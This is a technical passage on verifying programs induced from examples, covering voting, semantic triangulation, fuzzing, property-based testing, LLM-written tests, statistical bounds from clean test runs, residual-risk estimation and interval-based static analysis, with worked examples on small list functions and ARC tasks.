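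Detection was also weakest for some of the most accurate models. On HumanEval, disagreement revealed 92 per cent of the tasks with errors for Llama 3 8B, a small model, but only 30 per cent for Claude 4 Opus and 28 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. When a Claude model was wrong, its ten programs were usually wrong in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that some of these cases may reflect an ambiguous task or a faulty reference solution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a broader comparison, similarly reports that models share more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

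Shared mistakes also limit majority voting, which runs several programs on an input and accepts the most common output. If A, B, C and D vote on [-2,-1], 0 wins with two votes because C and D both return it by coincidence, although 0 is neither the largest nor the first element.

Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by human programmers often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the comparison with twelve language models on 224 contest-style problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability, the share of cases that passed every test, from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs. Switching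 to another model helped much more than switching to another programming language or prompt.

Voting is still better than picking a program at random. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 18 programs for each problem. They ran them all on automatically generated inputs, divided the programs into two groups by behaviour, and chose the most typical program from the larger group. This raised the share of problems solved by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points over taking a single program, depending on the model and the set of problems.

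A selection method of this kind fails if right and wrong programs behave identically on the inputs, or if none of the programs is right. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured both problems with a small coding model and model-written tests. On one benchmark, even the best possible use of the test results would have left the share of tasks solved 18.6 percentage points below the share that had a correct candidate. On another, 57 per cent of the tasks had no correct candidate even after 500 attempts.

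### Checking against a different problem

Dai and colleagues tried to make programs less likely to share the same mistake. One of their examples asks for a program that replaces the question marks in a string with letters so that the letters of a given target appear in order, though not necessarily next to each other. GPT-4o wrote a correct program with probability 0.07 and made its most common mistake with probability 0.23. Two independent attempts therefore agree on that mistake with probability 0.23², about 0.053, which is almost eleven times the probability that they agree on the correct behaviour (0.07², about 0.005).

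Semantic triangulation has the model solve a second, related problem that probably needs a different algorithm. If the first problem is to square a number, the second might be to list all numbers with a given square. For an input of 3, the first program should return 9. Given 9, the second program should return a list that includes 3, and the first program should return 9 for every other number on that list, here -3. Two correct programs pass this check. A wrong program passes only if the second program has an exactly matching error, which is much less likely when the two use different algorithms.

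The researchers proved that a suitable transformation of this kind beats simple agreement, under assumptions about how models make mistakes, including that the second problem is not much harder to solve correctly than the first. In experiments with three models on 175 contest problems, a program that passed the check was about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the best alternative check, which used model-written conditions on the output. The tool ran the check on generated inputs, so a pass did not prove that the program was correct.

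Semantic triangulation can expose an error in carrying out a clear instruction, but Dai and colleagues assume that the task description is unambiguous. Three demonstrations that fit both "return the largest" and "return the first element" are ambiguous, and reversing the problem does not resolve the ambiguity. A correct program for the reverse of either task would agree with the corresponding program, A or B, so agreement would not show which task was intended.

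## Fuzzing and property-based testing

Fuzzing and property-based testing need only one program, unlike methods that compare programs with each other. They check each run for a crash or against a property.

### Changing inputs until the program crashes

Many fuzzers start from a pool of valid inputs, called seeds, and run a loop. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes such a loop for Python functions.

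1. The fuzzer picks an input from the pool at random and changes it slightly. It may raise or lower a number by 1, or remove, repeat, insert or replace an item in a list.
2. It runs the program on the new input and records any crash or timeout.
3. If the new input is valid, it joins the pool, so that later rounds can change it further.

A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input executes, and favours inputs that reach new parts. Suppose the three demonstrations are the seeds for program A. None of them reaches the line inside the loop that updates the largest number so far, because each list starts with its largest number. If a mutation turns [5,4] into [5,6], that line runs for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps [5,6] and mutates it further.

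Coverage does not help find the fault in program C. The demonstration [3,1,2] already executes every line of C and both outcomes of its comparison, so a list of negative numbers adds no coverage.

The fuzzer will soon produce an empty list by removing items. A and B crash on it because they try to read its first element, while C and D return 0. The fuzzer therefore reports a problem with A, the program most people would want, and finds nothing wrong with C or D. It would also miss C's wrong answer of 0 for [-1], because C doesn't crash on that input.

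A post on the programming blog Made of Bugs describes a simple way around this limit. The tester adds an assertion, which stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false, and the fuzzer detects the violation as a crash. Any property can become an assertion, so the two methods differ mainly by convention. Fuzzers usually run whole programs on mutated or random data, whereas property-based tests usually call a single function with inputs of the right type.

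### Generators, properties and shrinking

Property-based testing became popular through QuickCheck, a library for the language Haskell that Claessen and Hughes published in 2000. Hypothesis is the best-known equivalent for Python. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim under test as

for every input x, pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

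Here f is the program, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property, which relates the input to the output. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so an input generator draws a sample, 100 inputs by default in Hypothesis. This test checks whether C always returns an element of the list:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
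def test_output_is_in_list(xs):
    assert C(xs) in xs
```

The line that starts with `@given` defines the generator, which produces non-empty lists of whole numbers. The last line states the property.

Suppose the generator produces [-17,-4,-230]. C returns 0, which is not in the list, so the test fails. Hypothesis then shrinks the input by trying simpler versions and keeping those that still fail. Removing elements might lead to [-4], and moving the number towards zero leads to [-1]. The list [0] passes and the generator does not allow an empty list, so Hypothesis reports [-1]. A reader can see at once from this list that a single negative number is enough to cause the failure, which is much harder to see from the original three numbers.

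The table gives the smallest failing input for each program and three possible properties.

| Property | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is an element of the list | none | none | [-1] | [1] |
| No element exceeds the output | none | [0,1] | none | [1] |
| The output is the first element | [0,1] | none | [-1] | [1] |

A wrong program can satisfy a property. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function that drops some elements but still passes a test that its output is in order. Among the list programs, B satisfies the first property and C satisfies the second. Only A satisfies both, because an element of the list that no other element exceeds must be the largest.

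### Where the property comes from

The demonstrations satisfy all three properties in the table, so they give no reason to prefer one to another. On the list [0,1], B violates "no element exceeds the output" and A violates "the output is the first element". A tester who chooses "no element exceeds the output" has already assumed that the demonstrator wants the largest number, and B's failure adds no evidence for that assumption.

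The assumption is harmless when the function's purpose is known. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a function called `biggest`, whose test requires the output to equal the last element of the sorted list. If the tester had only three demonstrations and no function name, that test would assume what the tester wants to find out.

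"The output is an element of the list" is a weaker assumption, since it is true of both the largest element and the first. But it can still be wrong. If a shopkeeper wants the best day's profit, or 0 when every day made a loss, C is the correct program but fails this property.

Testers of ordinary software can often take properties from its documentation. Naziri and colleagues sampled 500 property-based tests written by a language model and estimated that 78 per cent checked properties stated in documentation and 14 per cent checked properties stated in source code. An induced program's only documentation is usually its demonstrations, so the tester has to get properties from the demonstrator or guess what the demonstrator wants.

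Taking the property from the program itself can make the test useless. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes such a case in an air traffic control simulator. One test checked, to within 6 per cent, the width of the racetrack-shaped path that aircraft fly while waiting to land. A deliberate fault lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the path 24 per cent too narrow. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function at the same wrong speed. When Canedo replaced such values with independent ones, the property tests caught 21 of 46 inserted faults instead of 12. These numbers come from one system whose tests Canedo also wrote, but the mechanism is general. If someone reads program B and writes down "the output is the first element" as its property, B cannot fail the test.

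### Properties for grids and text

Some properties apply to every ARC task because they follow from the format. For example, a grid has at most 30 rows and each cell has one of ten colours, so a program whose output breaks either limit is wrong whatever the task's rule is. More informative properties apply only to some tasks.

| Property | Task where it holds | Task where it would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
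| The output grid is the same size as the input grid | Let loose blocks fall to the bottom | Cut out one shape and return it alone |
| The output uses only colours found in the input | Reflect the grid | Draw a green border around each pink rectangle |
| Swapping two colours in the input swaps them in the output | Reflect the grid | Draw a green border around each pink rectangle |
| The output is a continuous piece of the input text | Extract a phone number | Turn January into jan |
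| Putting the input in lower case first does not change the output | Turn January into jan | Extract the capital letters from a name |

The third and fifth properties are metamorphic relations, which state how a program's outputs on two related inputs should relate to each other. A standard example is sin(π − x) = sin(x). Testing whether a sine function satisfies this equation can expose an error without a table of sines.

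Let s be the operation that swaps two colours throughout a grid. The relation is f(s(x)) = s(f(x)), so swapping the colours in the input x and then running the program f must give the same grid as running f on x and then swapping the colours in the output. This is reasonable for a task such as reflection, where the rule doesn't depend on colour.

The border example is a real task that *ARC-GEN* uses to illustrate its generator. The input has three pink rectangles on a cyan background, some with holes. The output adds green borders and fills the holes with yellow. Swapping green and red leaves the input unchanged because it contains neither colour. Any program must therefore return the same grid as before, with green borders. The relation requires red borders, so the correct program fails the test.

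Metamorphic relations can also fail to detect obviously wrong programs. For example, reversing a list should not change its largest element. B violates this relation on [0,1], but D satisfies it on almost every list because it returns 0 for both the list and its reverse.

Writing a generator also requires guessing which inputs the rule is meant to cover. Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, wrote a generator for each of 400 ARC tasks. Hodel built new examples from scratch because fixed alterations such as recolouring can break a task's rule. The examples vary in grid size, colours and number of objects wherever the rule seemed to permit. Moffitt's ARC-GEN generators stay much closer to the original puzzles. Moffitt ran 108 reference programs from Li and colleagues' project on both sets of examples. All 108 passed on ARC-GEN's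 examples, but only four passed on Hodel's.

The other 104 programs are not necessarily wrong. They work on grids like those in the original tasks, and nobody knows whether the task designers meant the rules to cover the wider range. Hodel acknowledges that the true rule behind a task is not well defined.

### Wrong programs that had passed a benchmark

In 2023, Liu and colleagues measured how many model-written programs had passed the HumanEval benchmark only because its tests were weak. HumanEval had 164 short Python tasks, with an average of fewer than ten tests each. The researchers' system, EvalPlus, showed ChatGPT a correct solution to each task and asked for difficult inputs. It then mutated these inputs to produce more and discarded any that broke a stated precondition, such as a requirement that a number be positive. This raised the average to 764 tests per task. EvalPlus compared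 every program's outputs with those of the reference solution.

The share of tasks that GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent. One program that ChatGPT wrote was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. It had passed all the original tests but failed when both lists were [6,8,1].

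Most of the new tests were redundant, so the choice of inputs mattered more than their number. The researchers selected about 16 tests per task, largely by choosing those that exposed errors in other models' programs, and GPT-4 scored 78.0 per cent on them.

EvalPlus could detect wrong answers as well as crashes because it used reference solutions as oracles, but 18 of the original reference solutions were defective. One rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because a condition was missing brackets. Programming by example usually has no reference solution. The demonstrations can serve as seeds for mutation, but the tester still needs a property or another oracle to judge the new outputs.

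### Language models as test writers

Writing good properties takes effort, and researchers have increasingly used language models to do it. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) tried this on 40 functions from Python libraries. With the best model and prompts, about 42 per cent of the generated tests ran without error and passed.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used a language model as an agent that could run and revise its tests. The agent read the code and its documentation, proposed properties and wrote Hypothesis tests for them. When a test failed, the agent decided whether the program or the test was at fault, and it reported only what it considered real bugs. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, it examined 100 Python packages and produced 984 reports.

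One report concerned a function that splits a dictionary, a collection of labelled values, into smaller chunks. The property was that recombining the chunks should give the original dictionary. Hypothesis shrank the failure to a dictionary with two entries and a chunk size of one, for which the function returned the first entry twice and never returned the second. The package's maintainers accepted a fix.

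Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 of the 984 reports and judged 28 to be valid bugs and 22, or 44 per cent, to be mistaken. The sample came from the 80 per cent of reports that a model had scored highest, so the share of mistakes among all the reports may have been higher.

The agent made a mistake when testing a function that calculates the date of Easter. It checked the seemingly safe property that Easter always falls on a Sunday. For the year 2480, one of the function's options returned 19 April, a Friday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the option uses a different calendar system. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account of the project, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues conclude that when a package's code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide on the correct property. For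 an induced program, the demonstrator has to make that decision.

In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues tested the same agent, now with Claude Opus 5, on ten programs from five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and servers for language models. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 as new bugs and rejected three. Another 44 described real bugs that others had already reported, and 68 were still undecided.

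Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a fuzzer would not detect without a property to check. For example, the agent used the property that the text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB should give the same results as Python's. It found that ArangoDB returned null instead of an empty string when the original text was empty.

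Fuzzers were still better at finding crashes. In a 12-hour comparison on two compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found four, with none in common. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining a fuzzer's inputs with properties that a language model extracts from documentation.

The low number of rejections is a poor measure of how often the properties were right, because the researchers filtered the failures before reporting them. A model discarded those it classified as mistaken, and the researchers read and reproduced each of the rest. In a separate experiment, they examined 30 unfiltered test failures and found that nine were real faults. The other 21 came from tests that expected something the program did not guarantee, or were otherwise mistaken. Because the sample is so small, the true share of real faults could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

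These programs were mostly well documented, but someone testing an induced program has far less information to work from. When a property fails, the tester should doubt the property as well as the program. The tester can show the demonstrator the shrunk input, the list [-1], and ask what the output should be; if the answer is 0, the property was wrong.

### Properties and hand-picked examples

A unit test checks a program on particular inputs with known outputs, as a demonstration does. Ravi and Coblenz (2025) compared unit tests with property-based tests in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* by inserting small faults into 40 Python projects and running the projects' existing tests. According to Canedo's account, unit tests found 1,365 of the 1,610 faults that any test found, and property-based tests found 467. But the average property-based test found about 50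 times as many faults as the average unit test. Tests that check membership in a collection, such as "the output is an element of the list", were among the most effective.

*Teralizer* (2025), which describes a tool that turns unit tests into property-based ones, illustrates the difference between the two with a faulty absolute-value function. The function treats only 0 as non-negative, so it reverses the sign of positive numbers. A unit test that checks the absolute value of 0 still passes, but a property-based test that also includes positive numbers exposes the fault.

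Tanaka and colleagues compared property-based and example-based tests, both written by Claude 4 Sonnet, on 16 faulty HumanEval reference solutions. Each kind detected 11 of the 16 faults, and together they detected 13. Before counting, the researchers discarded 7 of 146 property-based tests (5 per cent) and 48 of 468 example-based tests (10 per cent) because the tests themselves were wrong. Five of the seven discarded property-based tests had logic errors, and the other two had coding errors such as missing arguments. In this experiment, the model made mistakes less often when it stated a property than when it predicted exact outputs.

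When only one kind of test found a fault, the reason was usually the choice of inputs. The property-based tests found that a Fibonacci function was too slow for large numbers because they tried numbers up to 100, while the examples stopped at 35. In another task, the program had to replace spaces with underscores, but it returned one underscore instead of two for a string of two spaces. The model had included that string among its examples, but the property-based tests' generator never produced it.

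A third program had to return one value for prime numbers and another for all others. It gave the wrong answer for 0 and negative numbers, and every property-based test missed this because its generator started at 1. Tests of the shopkeeper's program C would miss its error in the same way if the tester, having seen only positive figures in the records, wrote a generator that produced only positive numbers, because C would then always return an element of the list.

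## What a test run without failures shows

Hypothesis tries a property on 100 generated inputs by default. If a program passes all 100, the tester can use a short calculation to work out what this implies about inputs that the generator did not produce, provided that the 100 were independent random draws.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

A program's failure rate is the probability that it gives a wrong output on an input from the generator. As in the derivation of the formula for the number of further examples, a program with a failure rate of ε or more passes n independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. To rule out such a program, the tester needs an n that makes this no larger than some small number δ:

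(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln δ. Because ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, ln δ is about −2.9957 and ln(1 − ε) is about −0.0010005, so n must be at least 2,995. After about 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

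For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. A hundred such tests rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, but raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more.

The 95 per cent means that a program with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or more would pass 2,995 tests at most one time in twenty. The probability that a program that has passed them is good can be much lower than 95 per cent, because it also depends on how many bad programs there were to begin with. Suppose a system writes 1,000 programs, of which 990 have a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and 10 are perfect. About 50 of the 990 will pass by luck, so about five out of six programs that pass are bad. A tester who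 tries many candidates and keeps one that passes needs the larger number of tests that Wang and colleagues' formula gives for a whole set of programs.

The tester also has to recognise a wrong output. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points out that statistical guarantees cover only the errors that the tester's tools can detect. Program C never crashes, so 3,000 runs that look only for crashes would find no failures, and the resulting bound would apply only to crashes, not to wrong answers.

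### The same fault under different generators

If the demonstrator wants the largest number, C is wrong exactly when every number in the list is negative. How often that happens depends on the generator. In the first three rows of this table, each number is negative with probability one half, independently of the others.

| Lists that the generator produces | C's failure rate | Chance that C passes 3,000 tests |
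|---|---|---|
| One number | 1 in 2 | practically zero |
| Ten numbers | 1 in 1,024 | about 5% |
| Twenty numbers | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99.7% |
| Any length, no negative numbers | 0 | 100% |

The code and the fault are the same in every row. A tester who uses lists of twenty numbers will almost certainly see no failures and correctly conclude that C fails on fewer than 0.1 per cent of such lists. That conclusion does not apply to a shop that records one or two figures a day and has a bad week.

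The best generator for this purpose draws from inputs like those the program will receive in use, such as last month's records. Even then, the bound holds only if next month's records come from the same source.

### Two generators for the same puzzles

In a large-scale example from ARC, Hodel and Moffitt each wrote a set of generators for the same 400 tasks. Hodel's set, RE-ARC, covers a wider range of grids than Moffitt's *ARC-GEN*.

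For the task with green borders around pink rectangles, ARC-GEN by default produces only 15-by-15 grids with a cyan background and exactly three rectangles. A program that works only on 15-by-15 grids could pass a million of these examples. RE-ARC varies the size of the grid, the number of rectangles and their colours, so the same program would soon fail on its examples.

This helps explain why only four of the 108 reference programs from Li and colleagues' project passed on RE-ARC's examples. *ARC-GEN* reports this as a success rate of 3.7 per cent. Moffitt's script gives each task a single pass or fail, so the rate does not show whether the other 104 programs failed on most of RE-ARC's grids or only a few.

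In the same comparison, Hodel's own programs succeed on 16.25 per cent of tasks when they run on examples from Li and colleagues' project. That is 65 out of 400 tasks, but the project has examples for only 108, and the programs succeed on about 60 per cent of those.

A generator can also be narrower than the original puzzles. Moffitt notes that it would have been easier to generate only solid rectangles, and a program that ignored holes would then have passed. To guard against this, each ARC-GEN generator includes settings that reproduce every original pair for its task.

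Some failures are caused by errors in the generator. For *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), a coding agent wrote generators and checking programs for 609 tasks from ARC-AGI-2, and human reviewers corrected 19 of them. The same review procedure flagged 27 of RE-ARC's 400 tasks.

### A contest with 100,000 examples

The contest that used ARC-GEN's examples to exclude programs like D was code golf, in which the shortest correct program wins. *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* (NeurIPS, 2025) presents the contest as a way to collect concise programs that could become reference solutions for ARC.

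A program can store known outputs in many forms, such as large integers, sparse lists or compressed text. The 100,000 generated examples average 250 per task, and a program that stores only the original outputs will fail on nearly all of them. A contestant could store all 250 outputs for a task, but the program would then be far too long to compete. Even one byte per output would take 250 bytes, while the best public program for the first task took 58 bytes, according to *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* (2025), an account by a contestant whose team finished 19th.

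By the 3/n rule, 250 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1.2 per cent. But the rule assumes that nobody used the tests to write the program. The 19th-placed team gave a language model the generator's code, ran each program the model proposed on examples from the generator, and returned any failures to the model for another attempt. Because the model revised its program until it passed these examples, a tester would have to draw new ones after the program was finished to apply the bound.

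New examples from the same generator would still not reveal every shortcut. In one task, a cyan shape has to move down one row and turn red. The team's 47-byte program was:

```python
p=lambda g:[[v%3for v in r]for r in[g.pop()]+g]
```

The program moves the bottom row of the grid to the top and replaces every colour number with its remainder after division by 3. Cyan (8) therefore becomes red (2), and black (0) stays black. The generator always leaves the bottom row empty, so moving that row to the top shifts the shape down one row.

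The team's first version, at 152 bytes, moved the cyan cells one by one. The two programs agree on every grid the generator can produce, so no number of tests from it could separate them. If a cyan cell were in the bottom row, the long program would delete it, while the short one would make it reappear at the top in red. The puzzle does not determine which of them would be right.

### Estimating how much behaviour is still unseen

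The zero-failure bound uses only the fact that no test failed. A tester can learn more by recording what the program did in each run. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who use the animals they have caught to estimate how many species they have missed. Each test input corresponds to an animal, and the behaviour it triggers, such as the program's path through its code, corresponds to the animal's species.

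Suppose a tester runs program A on 20 lists, each with five different numbers in random order, and counts how often A updates the largest number so far.

| Updates | Lists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 |

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs. Only one behaviour, three updates, was seen exactly once in the 20 inputs, so the estimate is 1/20, or 5 per cent.

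This makes sense because only one of the 20 lists, the one with three updates, would have shown new behaviour if it had come last. Each of the other 19 produced the same behaviour as another list.

This case is small enough that we can work out the true answer. The only behaviour still missing is four updates, which happens when the five numbers are in ascending order. That is one of 120 possible orders, or about 0.8 per cent, so the estimate is six times the true value. With only 20 lists, the smallest estimate above zero is 5 per cent, so the estimate could hardly be accurate.

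The estimate also puts an upper bound on the risk of errors. If the tester counts a crash as a separate behaviour and has not yet seen one, the first crash will be a new behaviour, so the next input cannot be more likely to cause a crash than to show a new behaviour.

Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on a program that decodes JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimate of about 7 new paths per million inputs, or one for every 142,000 inputs, which AFL took about a minute and a half to run. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen below one new path per million inputs, or about one every 15 minutes.

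If these inputs had been independent, the 3/n rule would have given a much smaller upper limit on the crash rate, about 2.4 in 100 million after 24 hours. The Good-Turing method has the advantage of needing no oracle. It estimates how often the program will still do something nobody has examined, whether right or wrong.

A program can also give a wrong answer on a path that earlier runs have taken. Program C makes no updates on either [0] or [-1], but its answer is right on [0] and wrong on [-1]. A tester who classifies runs by the number of updates would put both in the same species and would not count the fault as new behaviour.

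Estimates of the total number of species are less steady. Böhme used the number of paths seen once and the number seen twice to estimate how many paths AFL could find in all. The counts after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

### When the fuzzer learns from its own results

The Good-Turing estimate, like the zero-failure bound, assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. AFL's inputs do not meet this assumption, because AFL is coverage-guided and each discovery changes which inputs it tries next.

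Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting distortion adaptive bias. As the fuzzer learns, its chance of finding a particular error rises, and estimates that don't account for this are much too low. An engineer who stops when such an estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer.

They proposed two kinds of correction, called Reset and Mean Local. Reset counts only behaviours that have occurred once since the fuzzer recently added an input to its pool. Mean Local makes a separate estimate for each input in the pool and combines them according to how often the fuzzer chooses each input for mutation.

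In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues predicted how quickly a fuzzer would reach new code later in its run. They took stretches of the run and shuffled the inputs within each one to remove any trend, then fitted a line to the resulting estimates. On four of five programs, their error was at most a tenth of that of a standard method from ecology.

A second problem also affects independent inputs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates it with an imaginary program in which one rare branch leads to about a thousand further steps. After 99 runs, four steps have occurred exactly once. The hundredth run enters the rare branch, and the count jumps to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one step that has occurred exactly once. Three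 runs do, so their estimate is 0.03.

On eight real programs with independent inputs, this version's median error was about a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. With an adaptive fuzzer, its estimates were on average about 33 times too high, compared with about 70 times for Mean Local. Reset's estimates were about 2,600 times too low. An estimate that is too high wastes computing time, but one that is too low can lead a tester to stop while errors are still easy to find.

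Someone checking a small induced program can avoid the problem by separating the two jobs. They can first look for failures with an adaptive fuzzer. Then, without changing the program, they draw a new set of independent inputs from a fixed generator and apply the zero-failure bound only to those inputs.

### A fault that random testing will not find

Program E behaves like A except when the first number in the list has one particular value:

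```python
def E(xs):
    if xs[0] == 604118273950:
        return 0
    return A(xs)
```

If the generator fills its lists with whole numbers from 0 to 10^12 − 1, all equally likely, E is wrong on one list in 10^12. A million random tests then have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the fault. A 95 per cent chance would require about three trillion tests, which would take almost a year at 100,000 tests a second.

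A very large operation could manage this. According to Böhme, Google's fuzzing service was running about 10 trillion tests a day in 2018, across more than 50 projects. But if E also required a particular second number, it would be wrong on one list in 10^24, and the whole service would need about 800 million years. Each extra digit in the condition multiplies the number of tests needed by ten and adds one character to the program.

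Anyone who opens the file can see the branch on its second line, copy the number into a list, run E once and watch it return 0. A line-coverage report would also point to the problem, because the tests would never have run `return 0`.

Examples like this are a traditional objection to extrapolating from tests. In a passage that Böhme quotes, the computer scientist John Rushby argues that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour varies continuously, but a program can behave quite differently on two neighbouring inputs.

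Böhme replies that the statistical methods do not assume continuity, and that typical programs do not resemble such counterexamples. The first point is right, because the derivation of the bound does not depend on whether similar inputs give similar outputs. For the same reason, the bound limits only the share of inputs on which the program fails, and cannot show whether it fails on any particular input. The second point is a generalisation about ordinary software, so it offers little reassurance about a program designed to misbehave or a rule with a genuine but rare exception.

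A fault that is rare in testing may also be common in use. If a shop's till records each cancelled sale with the code 604118273950, E could fail every day.

### The same bound for a neural predictor

The zero-failure bound applies to any fixed system, whether or not its code is available, provided the test inputs are independent and there is a way to judge the outputs. If a transductive predictor answers 3,000 random inputs correctly from the same demonstrations, its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, as it would be for a program. If the predictor chooses its answers partly at random, the failure rate includes that randomness. Alice, who wondered whether Bob had learned the program or only a close approximation, can put the same limit on his error rate without seeing his code.

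Programs and networks differ in how long each run takes. Bringing the limit down to one failure in a million takes about three million tests. A short Python function that handles 100,000 lists a second finishes them in 30 seconds, while a network that takes one second per answer needs 35 days unless several copies run at once. If a person has to judge every output, the judging takes equally long for both and will usually take longer than the runs.

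A network with a fault as rare as E's would pass the same random tests as E. Unlike E, it has no second line where a reader could find the fault, although researchers have begun to use a network's weights to estimate the probability of some rare outputs.

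## Static analysis of all inputs at once

Static analysers can automatically look for faults like the one in program E, which random testing would almost never find. The second premise of the case for induced programs is that such tools can draw conclusions about inputs nobody has tried. This is true, but a theorem from 1951 limits what any tool can conclude.

### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour concerns what a program does, such as "it never returns a negative number", rather than its text, such as "it contains an if-statement". The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

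The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing, that no method can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect method for telling whether a function ever returns a negative number. To find out whether some program Q stops, they could write this function:

```python
def F(xs):
    Q()
    return -1
```

F returns -1 if Q stops and never returns if Q runs forever. The method would therefore reveal whether Q stops, which Turing proved impossible. For another property, only the last line changes. It must run a program that differs in that property from one that never returns.

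The theorem rules out a tool that gives a definite and correct answer for every program. It still allows proofs about a particular program, such as A, on its own. Møller and Schwartzbach conclude in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate. For instance, a tool may sometimes answer "possibly" or consider only lists up to a certain length. It may also accept only programs in a language too weak to express every possible Q.

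An analysis that sometimes returns "possibly" can still be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when some allowed input breaks it. The drawback is false alarms, warnings about failures that no real input causes.

### Following intervals through a loop

Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of values instead of actual values. In interval analysis, each description is a lower and an upper bound. The interval [2,5] stands for every number from 2 to 5, and adding 1 to it gives [3,6]. Where two paths through the program meet, the analysis takes the smallest interval that contains both paths' intervals.

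Program C sets `best` to 0 and replaces it whenever it reads a larger number. The following analysis covers lists of whole numbers of any length.

1. Before the loop, the interval for `best` is [0,0].
2. The next element x can be any whole number, but the program copies it into `best` only if it is greater than `best`. It must then be at least 1, so the new value is in [1,∞).
3. The program may or may not have copied x. The smallest interval that contains both [0,0] and [1,∞) is [0,∞).
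4. A second pass, starting from [0,∞), gives [0,∞) again. Further passes cannot change it, so the analysis stops.

C therefore never returns a negative number, whatever the list. This result covers infinitely many inputs, whereas 3,000 successful test runs only put an upper bound on how often C fails. The largest element of [-2,-1] is -1, so the result also proves that C does not always return the largest element.

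For some loops, the analysis never settles in this way. In *Static Program Analysis Part 5*, Møller and Schwartzbach analyse a loop that adds 1 to a variable y on each pass. The interval for y grows from [0,1] to [0,2] to [0,3], without end. They fix this with widening, which replaces each interval with the smallest interval that contains it and has both ends in a fixed, finite set. With the set −∞, 0, 1, 7 and ∞, the interval for y goes from [0,1] to [0,7] to [0,∞) and stops there.

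Widening loses precision. In the same program, it gave the interval [7,∞) for a variable x that always ends up as 8. A further step, called narrowing, applied the ordinary analysis again to the widened result and restored the exact value [8,8].

An analysis can also prove more if it models the code more closely. If it ignored the condition `x > best` in program C, x could be any number in step 2, and the analysis would prove nothing about the output. For program A, it proves nothing about the output even if it includes the condition, because `best` starts as the first element, which can be any number.

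### Real warnings and false alarms

Interval analysis cannot prove that A returns an element of its list. If the list is [3,8], the interval for the output runs from 3 to 8, which includes 5. An analyser using only this interval has to falsely warn that A might return a number that is not in the list.

The analyser can solve the problem by instead recording, for each variable, whether its value is certainly a copy of a list element. In A, `best` starts as a copy and only receives other copies, so the output is always an element. The same is true of B. The analyser warns about C because `best` starts as the constant 0, about D because its outputs come from a table, and about E because of the line `return 0`.

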